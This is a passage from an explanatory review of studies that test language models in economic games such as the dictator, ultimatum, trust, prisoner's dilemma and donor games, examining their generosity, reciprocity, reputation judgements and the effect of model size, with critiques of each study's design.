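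The reasons models gave for their offers also raise doubts about the motive. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. That reasoning is sensible in an ultimatum game, but here a refusal does not reduce the dictator's payoff. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore be a bargaining strategy carried over from the ultimatum game.

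The models' offers also depended on whether they were advising or playing. When Cook and colleagues asked Mistral Small 3.1 to advise the player dividing the money, it recommended giving about 1 per cent. When they asked it to act as that player in the same game, it gave about 44 per cent. Llama 4 Scout changed in much the same way. Both models can evidently find the selfish offer, since they recommend it when advising another player.

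Only the two Llama 4 models allow a comparison of size within one family and generation. When addressed directly as the dictator, Scout gave about 46 per cent and the larger Maverick about 20 per cent. Cook and colleagues take this difference as a sign that size can substantially influence preferences. The direction matches Leng and Yuan's LLaMA result, but this is one pair of models, and Scout's estimates are very imprecise. The remaining models show no clear trend with size. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, gave nothing, while models with 13 and 14 billion often gave half.

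Evidence that models are strongly averse to inequality is less consistent in other games. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated Gemma's aversion to being behind (*α*) at about 0.45 and its aversion to being ahead (*β*) at about 0.54 in the ultimatum game, whereas people usually dislike being behind more. As a responder, Gemma accepted any positive offer, though by the standard formula an *α* of 0.45 should lead it to refuse anything below about 24 per cent of the pot. Because this result covers only one model, it can't show whether model size matters.

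In *Outraged AI* (2025), by contrast, GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished unfair splits more often than people did, and the cost of punishing affected them less. They punished much more at 16–14 than at 15–15, but about as much at 20–10 as at 16–14. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, dislike of inequality grows in proportion to the gap, so a simple rule against unequal splits describes these models better. The four models differ in developer, generation and training, so the effect of size is unknown.

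### What happens when the game looks different

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game, a method they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position. If the buyer declines, the trader closes the position at its full market value. The trader therefore does best by offering no discount, just as the dictator does best by giving nothing.

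Offers fell towards zero as the wording became more technical and the other party more anonymous. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. Cook and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and think masking works at least partly by making the models rely less on training text about dictator games. Another, more ordinary explanation is that a trader has no obvious reason to give money to an institutional buyer. Many people who would share $10 with a stranger would charge a bank the full price. Masking shows that the even split depends on the social setting, but not that the model was only repeating its training text.

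A control vector changes a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" versus "fair and equitable agent". They recorded how the model's internal activations differed between the two, then added a multiple of that difference while the model played. Pushing towards "rational" moved offers in the ordinary dictator game towards zero, and pushing towards "fair" moved them towards half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers.

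Cook and colleagues built the vectors entirely from currency-trading prompts, but the vectors also worked on the ordinary game. So the models seem to represent something like fairness versus self-interest in a way that carries over between settings. Personas had much less effect. Biographies of fictional Americans, given to the models as personas, explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent in any other model tested.

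### Offers above half

The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot explain a dictator who gives away most of the money, yet some models do this. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the dictator game, running each wording ten times. It then varied the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation), the amount and the unit. Most models typically chose an even split. Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away more than half. Qwen 2.5 7B kept more than the other models did.

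Small changes to the prompt affected how much some models gave. Gemini was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. Several models from other developers became more generous when given DeepSeek's system prompt. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split in nearly all conditions.

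Each of the eight models comes from a different developer, so the study cannot isolate the effect of size. Qwen was the most selfish model and the smallest with a published size, but its training differed from the rest. A ranking of models by selfishness can also change with the form of the question. Leng and Yuan found Llama 3 70B close to purely self-interested in an experiment where most choices offered no even split. When given a sum to divide freely, the same model split it evenly or gave most of it away.

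Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found an even wider range in the ultimatum game. They tested six models with pots from $10 to $10,000, varying whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the responder was a person or another AI. These are the average offers:

| Model | Average offer (% of the pot) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 |
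| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 |

Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, close to the human average of about 40 per cent. OpenAI's newest models offered less, which is consistent with the low figure for GPT-5 mini.

Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half an "altruistic mode" and suspect that training on human feedback has made some models too accommodating. They didn't compare models before and after that training, so this is a guess. Many of the models' explanations suggest caution instead. When advising a person how to divide $10 with an AI, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to make a payoff more likely. That is a poor way to maximise expected earnings, but the stated aim is still to earn something.

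The answer format might also explain some of the offers close to 100 per cent. The prompt gives the model $10 "to distribute" between itself and the other player, and the model must then fill in one amount to keep and one to "distribute". A model that enters the whole $10 under "distribute" has to enter zero under "keep" so that the amounts add up to $10, and the program records a gift of everything.

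Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of its achievable payoff each proposer gave up. For human responders, they assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25 per cent of the pot. A proposer could then keep at most 75 per cent, so one who offered half gave up a third of that maximum. For AI responders, they used the average minimum offer that the same model gave as acceptable.

When the models played for themselves, the forgone share of payoff rose from 8 per cent with AI responders to 60 per cent with human ones for GPT-5 mini, and from 11 to 65 per cent for Mistral. Llama 3.3 70B forwent about 96 per cent in both cases. Mistral lost money by offering people too much. GPT-5 mini offered people only about 18 per cent of a $10 pot. This is below the assumed threshold for acceptance, so the calculation treats the offers as refused and the payoff as zero. A large forgone payoff is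 therefore not always a sign of generosity. When DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini advised a person, however, they forwent less against humans than against AIs.

The two Llama models allow only a rough comparison by size, because they also belong to different releases, 3.2 and 3.3. On average, the 3-billion-parameter model offered more than the 70-billion one. But when they played a $10 game for themselves against another AI, the larger model offered more, roughly 92 per cent compared with 83 per cent. Its average was lower because it cut its offer to about 20 per cent when advising a person.

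### Sacrifices that raise the total

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, built a simulation in which an agent can increase the total payoff by giving up some of its own, which none of these games allows. They placed 225 agents at random in nine city blocks, each with room for 50. An agent is best off in a block that is exactly half full, and slightly more than half full is better than slightly less.

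This creates a conflict between the individual and the group. Suppose one block has 20 residents and another has 30. Under the study's formula, each resident of the emptier block has a utility of 0.80 and each resident of the fuller one has 0.90. An agent that moves from the emptier block to the fuller one gains 0.08, while everybody else loses 1.36 in total. An agent that moves the other way loses 0.06, and everybody else gains 1.38.

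An agent in this simulation needs to value other people's utility at only about 4 per cent of its own to make the helpful move (this is the weight *w* in the simple formula for distributional preferences). The prompts also tell agents to consider overall utility as well as their own. The simulation is therefore a fair test of whether models will accept a small loss for a large collective gain, but it gives only weak evidence of how much they would give up unprompted.

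With no way to communicate, some models often acted altruistically while others almost never did. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions, 54 per cent counted as altruistic, compared with 52 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 31 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1. The societies of all three models reached the best possible distribution. The share of altruistic actions was 0.3 per cent for o1-mini, and zero for o3-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B. A public message board raised Qwen's share to 23 per cent and o1-mini's to 3 per cent, but left o3-mini's at zero.

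Li and colleagues count moves that help the group at no cost to the agent as "altruistic", so these percentages overstate real sacrifice. The percentages may also be based on very few moves. Gemini's figures, for example, exactly match 7 altruistic moves out of 13.

The selfish group consists of two "mini" models and one with 7 billion parameters, while the altruistic group includes Google's then-flagship model and DeepSeek's main models. This split is consistent with larger models sacrificing more, but no developer appears in both groups, so the developer could equally explain it. Weaker models may also fail to work out which actions help others. Without the message board, a third of Qwen's actions hurt both itself and the group.

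High payoffs for other players don't establish that a model is altruistic. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) inferred almost no altruism from models' choices in games where their partners still did well. In one of these games, players draw on a shared resource and taking too much reduces the returns, so a player who cares only about its own earnings holds back, which also benefits its partner. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models swapping goods with another recipient were significantly more likely to make swaps that benefited both sides and significantly less likely to make swaps that helped the other recipient but left themselves worse off.

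### Dividing things among other people

In some tasks, a model divides something among others and receives nothing itself, so it has no payoff to give up. Similarly, a judge who divides an estate equally between two heirs shows a view about fairness but isn't being generous, because the money isn't the judge's. Results from these tasks show how a model weighs the total payoff against equality, but not whether it would give up any of its own payoff to increase either.

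Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models as allocators. Each allocator assigns a long series of questions to 12 smaller language models of varying ability, and each assignment counts as a work opportunity for the recipient. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to their cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when every recipient gets the same number of questions. The overall score is efficiency multiplied by fairness.

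DeepSeek V3 came first and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, came last. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly towards efficiency at the expense of equality. That doesn't describe GPT-5 well, since it was both less fair than DeepSeek V3 (0.42 against 0.59) and less efficient (44 against 54). They also found that high-ranking chatbots tended to rely more on the ability ratings they received at the start than on the recipients' actual results, so the low scores may reflect bad judgement more than a preference for high output. Two simple rules, always choosing the recipient with the fewest tasks and favouring the most efficient recipients, each beat all 20 models. Random assignment beat 15 of the models.

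The preferences also changed easily. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency.

General capability predicted the overall score poorly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on Arena, a leaderboard for general conversational ability, but ranked 13th and 19th on the overall score. For most of these models, the product tier is the only clue to size. Claude Opus 4 was fairer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 (0.55 against 0.49) but much less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro was barely fairer than Gemini 2.5 Flash and also less efficient. Two pairs of commercial models are too few to establish an effect of size.

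### Giving way to a partner

People also make concessions without giving anything away, such as agreeing to a plan that is riskier or safer than they would like. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared how 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, and 764 people make such concessions. Each player chose among nine places to forage, and places with larger rewards carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. After practising alone, the players formed pairs. Each pair foraged at the midpoint of its members' two choices and shared the gains and losses equally.

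Okada and colleagues then estimated how much weight each player gave to the place it expected its partner to choose. A weight of 0 means ignoring the partner, and 1 means matching them. People averaged 0.34 and the agents 0.21, and 42 per cent of the agents had a weight of 0 or below. The agents still moved towards their partners overall. The cautious member of a pair of agents moved further than the bold one, while the reverse was true among people.

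This weight applies to the partner's preferred level of risk, not to the partner's earnings, which always equalled the player's own. Okada and colleagues also gave each agent a persona with a stated attitude to risk, which may have made the agents less likely to compromise, since following a persona closely leaves less room to do so. They tested only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger or more capable one would concede more.

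## Do models return help and harm from the same partner?

In most of the games so far, the other player had done nothing to earn a gift or deserve a refusal. When two players meet repeatedly, each can return the other's help or harm, which is called direct reciprocity. A cooperation rate alone cannot show whether a player does this.

### Two rates and three strategies

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two rates describe how a player responds to its partner. The after-help rate is how often the player cooperates when its partner cooperated in the previous round. The after-harm rate is how often it cooperates when its partner defected in that round, and is a simple measure of forgiveness. The gap between the two rates shows how much the player's cooperation depends on its partner's previous move.

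Here are ten invented rounds, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| Model | C | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | C | C |

The partner cooperates in rounds 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The model cooperates in five of the six rounds that follow these, so its after-help rate is 83 per cent. The partner defects in rounds 3, 6 and 8, and the model cooperates in only one of the three rounds that follow these, round 9. Its after-harm rate is therefore 33 per cent, and the gap between the two rates is 50 percentage points.

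Game theorists compare players with a few standard strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Unconditional cooperation ignores the partner altogether. Against the same partner, they would score as follows:

| Player | After-help rate | After-harm rate | Overall cooperation |
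|---|---|---|---|
| The invented model | 83% | 33% | 70% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Grim trigger | 33% | 0% | 30% |
| Unconditional cooperation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The invented model and tit-for-tat cooperate equally often but respond differently to the partner. Grim trigger's after-help rate depends on when the partner first defects. If the partner defected in round 1, the rate would be zero, and grim trigger would look almost like a player that always defects. If the partner never defected, all three strategies would cooperate in every round, and the after-harm rate would be undefined.

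Forgiveness matters most when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating for 3 points each per round, with the payoffs in the earlier table, and one defects by accident. They then take turns defecting, so each alternates between 5 points and 0, an average of 2.5. Two grim trigger players would soon both defect in every round and get 1 point each. Players who overlooked the mistake would return to 3.

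### GPT-4 after one defection

The best-known experiment on forgiveness tested models that have all since been replaced by newer ones. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against each of several simple programs. One always cooperated, and another defected in round 1 but cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 always cooperated with the first program. Against the second, it cooperated in round 1 and then defected in the other nine, as grim trigger would.

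Playing this way earned GPT-4 90 points against the program that defected once, whereas always cooperating would have earned 72. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points, and defecting against a cooperator gave 10.

Some of the other models responded more oddly to their partners. Llama 2 never defected, even against a program that always did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did roughly the opposite of reciprocating, defecting in nine of ten rounds against a program that always cooperated but in only four of ten against the one that always defected.

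Akata and colleagues changed the option letters, the order of the options, the currency, the cover story and the length of the game, and GPT-4 still rarely cooperated again after the partner defected. When they told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it still defected in all ten rounds, so a failure to predict the partner's moves does not explain its refusal to cooperate.

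GPT-4 became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues, in their 2023 preprint, told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It then began to cooperate again in round 3. People also forgive more readily when they know this. The temperature was zero, so repeated runs would have been nearly identical, and the evidence comes more from these changes to the prompt than from a large sample of games.

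Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own had a smaller effect. In an experiment with 195 people, this slightly increased how often both players cooperated but did not significantly change the people's scores. GPT-4 also played no differently in the final round or when the chance of another round varied. People often cooperate more when they expect to meet again, but GPT-4 seems to have followed a fairly fixed rule instead of taking future rounds into account.

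### Partners who defect at random

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used longer games and less predictable partners. It tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which are also obsolete now. Each model played 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history of play, and the models answered most of the questions with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

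All three models cooperated more with more cooperative partners. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with partners that mostly defected, and it fell short of full cooperation even with a partner that never defected. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners that cooperated less than 40 per cent of the time. Above that level its cooperation rose steeply, most sharply when the partner cooperated in 60 to 70 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30 per cent of rounds with every partner that ever defected, but in nearly 100 per cent with the one that never did.

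Grim trigger would produce a similar jump. If a partner cooperates 90 per cent of the time, its first defection comes in round ten on average, so grim trigger cooperates in only about 10 of the 100 rounds. When Fontana and colleagues compared the models' moves with standard strategies, grim trigger was the best match for Llama 3 however hostile the partner was. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled grim trigger with hostile partners and unconditional cooperation with friendly ones. None of the three models combined the traits that make tit-for-tat successful, which are never defecting first, retaliating promptly and forgiving.

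Defecting in every round earns the most points against a random partner, because the partner doesn't respond to how it is treated and cooperating cannot bring any later reward. The prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, so Llama 3, which Fontana and colleagues call exploitative, had good reason to defect. The claim that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were "nicer than humans" is also hard to assess, because the human figures come from experiments where people played with other people, who could respond to them.

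The amount of history in the prompt also affected how Llama 2 played. Against a program that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds. It continued to defect when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it gradually began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated almost all the time. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured positive options and used long prompts poorly. Its return to cooperation therefore looks more like a result of these tendencies than forgiveness.

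### Repaying trust

The trust game lets players vary how strongly they respond to a partner. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, ran it on the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. In their version, both players start with 12 points. The sender can pass 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which are tripled, and the receiver can return any share of its total. If the sender passes 8 points, the receiver has 36 and must return 22 per cent of them for the sender to break even.

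In a single game, the chatbots sent about half their points, much as people did, but returned more (between 23 and 32 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for people). In the first round of a six-round game, ChatGPT-4 again returned more than people did (51 per cent compared with 34 per cent), but Claude and Bard returned less (17 to 21 per cent).

The larger difference was in how players responded to each other over the six rounds. The table shows how much the share sent or returned changed when the partner's share rose by 10 percentage points.

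| Player | Change in share sent, after higher repayment | Change in share returned, after a larger transfer |
|---|---|---|
| People | +14 points | +3 points |
| ChatGPT-4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Bard | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Claude | −2.3 | +1.0 |

People sent much more to partners who had repaid them well. The chatbots barely changed how much they sent, and Claude sent slightly less. Some of these small effects disappeared or reversed in a version where a die roll could end the game early, so Ou and colleagues regard them as unstable.

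The design may partly explain the weak response. Each request asked a chatbot to play both sides of 30 single games or five repeated ones, so it had no independent partner to respond to. The human sample was also narrow, with 82 women from an earlier experiment on testosterone.

Telling a chatbot to be selfish or unselfish changed the amounts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching to another chatbot. In the single game, ChatGPT-4 sent 23 per cent when told to be selfish and 73 per cent when told to be unselfish. This is unsurprising, since the instruction nearly specifies the answer, but it means a developer's prompt can matter more than the choice of model. With either instruction, ChatGPT-4 also responded more consistently to its partner in the game that could end early.

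### What happens when players can see more of the past

Reciprocity requires some record of what a partner did, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that a longer record often reduces cooperation. They tested seven models in games of up to 500 rounds, and all players in a game ran on the same model. The prompt showed between 0 and 80 past rounds, depending on the condition. It also told players that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, and that they should maximise their long-run payoff.

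The experiment included a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The "trust game" was a simplified version in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the fourth game, the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, with a bonus of 2 for the player who made it and a penalty of 2 for the other. If both claim 5, each earns 5, but a player who claims 4 against 5 earns 6 and the other earns 2. A player also gains by undercutting a claim of 4 or 3 by one point, so only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

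The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices with 2 visible rounds and then with 80, when the models reasoned before choosing.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
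| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 32 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |

Liu and colleagues class 10 of these 28 combinations of model and game as stable and the other 18 as showing a "memory curse". This division is slightly too sharp. In the trust game, Mistral's fall from 38 to 35 per cent counts as a case of the curse, while Qwen counts as stable although its cooperation dipped to 90 per cent with 10 visible rounds. Most of the other falls are too large for their classification to be in doubt. No model was stable in all four games, so stability depends on the game as well as the model.

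Most models rarely cooperated in the public goods and trust games when they could see no history, and cooperated much more when they could see two rounds. Liu and colleagues think longer records reduce cooperation because one defection prompts another, and both stay visible in an 80-round record long after they would have dropped out of a two-round record.

They tested this explanation in the trust game by replacing up to 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models even though the number of visible rounds stayed the same, which is good evidence that the content of the record matters and not only its length. But the invented rounds changed the model's own past moves as well as its partner's, so the model could have been continuing its own pattern instead of rewarding the partner.

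They also paired a player that could see 2 rounds with one that could see 80. In the trust game, the player with the longer record cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from the players' roles, because the game's payoffs are not symmetrical and player 1 always has the shorter record in the reported pairs.

The evidence about reasoning style is less conclusive. Liu and colleagues counted words in the models' reasoning and found more forward-looking language in the stable cases. As the record grew, cooperative words became less common, while defensive words stayed about as common as before. But their list of forward-looking terms includes phrases such as "mutual benefit" and "maintain cooperation", which a model would naturally use when things were already going well.

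They then trained Mistral on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. Cooperation also rose in two games outside the training data, from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned cooperation more than forward-looking reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two.

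Removing the written reasoning often prevented the collapse. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, the same in 7 and lower in 4. In the trust game, Llama 3.3 cooperated in 100 per cent of its choices without reasoning and 7 per cent with it. In the public goods game, reasoning instead raised Gemma 3's cooperation from zero to 53 per cent.

The two GPT-OSS models mostly collapsed in both conditions. OpenAI trained them as reasoning models, so asking for only a final answer may not have stopped them from reasoning. In the no-reasoning condition, several models behave much as they do with reasoning when exactly three rounds are visible, then revert at five, which may point to an error in the three-round runs. Experiments that compare reasoning models with ordinary ones test the effect of reasoning more directly.

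### Cooperation that isn't reciprocity

A player that always cooperates does not reciprocate, because it would treat a partner who harmed it the same as one who helped. In the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning, five of the seven models cooperated in virtually every round even when they could see no history, so they could not have been returning help.

The models that cooperated in every round with a visible history are harder to interpret. Both players ran on the same model and neither defected, so there was no harm to respond to. These models might forgive a defection, retaliate once or never cooperate again. The retrained Mistral is also hard to interpret, since it might have become a more patient partner or one that anybody could exploit.

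Some models that cooperated fully did respond to the situation. When Gemma 3 reasoned first, it cooperated in 3 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see no history and in 100 per cent when it could see one previous round. To test whether it reciprocates, researchers would need to make its partner defect at chosen points and compare Gemma 3's next moves with those in otherwise identical games without those defections.

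### Reciprocity and model size

The older experiments provide little evidence that larger models reciprocate more. Fontana and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 that both have 70 billion parameters, yet Llama 2 cooperated far more with a partner that occasionally defected. That difference must come from something other than size, such as data or post-training. Akata and colleagues tried smaller models, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but left them out of the main experiments because they chose whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time. If cooperation were listed first, such a model would appear almost perfectly cooperative without responding to its partner.

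The two GPT-OSS models allow the best comparison because they belong to the same family and generation and their sizes are published. With two visible rounds, the larger model cooperated more in all four games, by 8 to 64 percentage points. With 80 visible rounds, it kept a large lead only in the prisoner's dilemma, where its cooperation rate was 100 per cent and the smaller model's was 21 per cent. In the public goods game, both models' cooperation rates fell to about 5 per cent.

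Liu and colleagues conclude that stability does not simply follow from parameter count, and size predicts it poorly across the seven models. Qwen, with 32 billion parameters, stayed cooperative in three games, while the larger GPT-OSS did so in one. Even the GPT-OSS comparison covers only cooperation between copies of the same model. To test whether size affects reciprocity, researchers would have to give both GPT-OSS models the same helpful and harmful partners and compare their after-help and after-harm rates.

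## Do models reward those who have helped others?

Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, so it can occur between strangers, whereas direct reciprocity requires meeting the same partner again. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Wedekind and Milinski found that people were more inclined to help those who had helped others. Researchers have since tested whether language models do the same, including when helping means giving something up.

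### When helping a stranger pays

In the donor game, helping costs the donor *c* and gives the recipient a larger benefit *b*, and the donor can gain only through reputation. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund worked out when that is enough to sustain helping. Suppose nearly everybody is a discriminating helper, who helps unless they know that the recipient has refused others. Let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. If each player acts once as donor and once as recipient, their earnings are:

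helper: *b* − *c*

free-rider: (1 − *q*) × *b*

The free-rider pays nothing but gets help only from donors who don't know its record. Helpers do better when *q* is greater than *c*/*b*.

If a donor gives up 1 point to help and the recipient gains 3, a helper earns 2 points. A free-rider earns 1.5 points, less than the helper, when donors know the record half the time, but 2.4 when they know it only a fifth of the time. Helpers and free-riders earn the same when *q*, the probability that a donor knows the record, is one third. If the recipient gains only 2 points, donors need to know the record more than half the time for helpers to earn more than free-riders.

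This result depends on the other players. In a population where nobody helps, a lone helper loses 1 point and gets nothing back. Unconditional helpers can also undermine cooperation. While there are no free-riders, they earn as much as discriminating helpers, so they can become common by chance. A free-rider who then arrives will get help from many players.

### Judging an act by its target

The simplest way to keep a record is image scoring, in which a donor's score rises with each act of help and falls with each refusal. Its main weakness, according to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), is that it treats punishing a bad recipient the same as exploiting a good one. Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben because he has never helped anyone. Her score falls, and the next donor may refuse her. She would have protected her reputation by helping Ben, so image scoring discourages the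 refusals that keep free-riders in check.

Other norms also take the recipient's reputation into account. The four norms below agree that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. They differ in how they rate a donor who meets a bad recipient:

| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
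| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, Ana keeps her good reputation when she refuses to help Ben. Theorists call this justified punishment. All of the "leading eight" share this feature. These are the eight combinations of norm and strategy that can keep cooperation stable when every reputation is either good or bad.

Some of the eight also depend on the donor's own reputation. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) calls the strategy in the first, L1, contrite because a donor in bad standing helps in order to repair its reputation.

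### Ten generations of donors

The first well-known test of whether language models could develop such norms on their own used three models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents, all running on the same model, play 12 rounds of a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. Each round, half the agents acted as donors and chose how much to give, and the recipient received double that amount. The agents then swapped roles and changed partners, and Vallinder and Hughes designed the pairings so that nobody would meet a former partner.

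A donor saw what share the recipient had given to its previous partner, what share that partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. This was enough to show whether a stingy recipient had been dealing with a stingy partner, which is the minimum a donor needs to know for punishment to be justified.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived and six new ones replaced the rest. Each new agent received the survivors' strategies and final scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into its own strategy. The models' parameters never changed, so information passed between generations only as text in a prompt. Vallinder and Hughes ran the ten-generation experiment five times for each model.

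Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents grew richer over the generations on average, while GPT-4o's became slightly poorer in all five runs. Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and several runs improved and then crashed. The agents' strategies diverged in the same way. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to start by giving 20 per cent, while one in the tenth generation planned to start with 6 per cent and never give more than 42. In the Claude examples, the opening gift rose from 40 per cent to 62. The later Claude strategy also used a weighted formula, in which the recipient's last donation counted for 76 per cent and the donation before it in the chain for 19.

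Differences in final wealth exaggerate the differences in generosity, because donations compound. If every agent gives half of its units each time, the average agent ends with about 390 units. At 60 per cent it ends with about 930, and at 100 per cent with 30,720.

Claude also failed to build cooperation in two of its five runs, where first-generation donations averaged 44 and 47 per cent, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society must start above some threshold of generosity to avoid collapse. That is plausible, but five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

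It is less clear that Claude's agents succeeded by rewarding good reputations. They made larger opening donations than the others, and new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Both would raise donations even if no agent looked at another's record. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the chain to a single past donation, Claude's improvement shrank and Gemini's disappeared, so the record probably mattered. But a donor can also learn from a longer chain how generous the population is, and the agents may have been responding to that.

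The rules for survival also discouraged giving. The prompt told agents that only the best-performing half would continue, and a donor who gave away 10 units increased a rival's total by 20. GPT-4o's caution may therefore have been a reasonable strategy for a tournament.

### Paying to punish

In a second version, donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average wealth rose further, GPT-4o's hardly changed and Gemini's fell substantially. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.65 per cent and Claude's in 0.06 per cent.

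Claude's rate amounts to roughly four punishments in about 7,200 encounters over five runs. Punishment this rare can hardly have raised wealth directly. The threat of punishment may have raised it, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, or the difference may be chance variation between runs.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also links heavy punishment to poor results. In it, 11 models played a public goods game in which they could pay to punish each other. The more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions tended to fall (rank correlation −0.84). The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 never punished, and their contributions did not change. The correlation doesn't show which came first, because falling contributions could also provoke punishment.

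The generational experiment doesn't support a simple link between size and cooperation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which belonged to a smaller tier, did better than the full-size GPT-4o when punishment was unavailable. But the experiment included only one model from each developer, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of training.

### How models judge a donor

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested whether 21 models recognise a good reputation. They wrote 43,200 prompts in which one person helps another, or refuses to, in situations involving things like money or food. Each prompt included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, good or bad, and asked for a verdict on the donor. The models gave up nothing whichever verdict they chose, so the study doesn't show whether they would make a sacrifice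 to help somebody with a good reputation.

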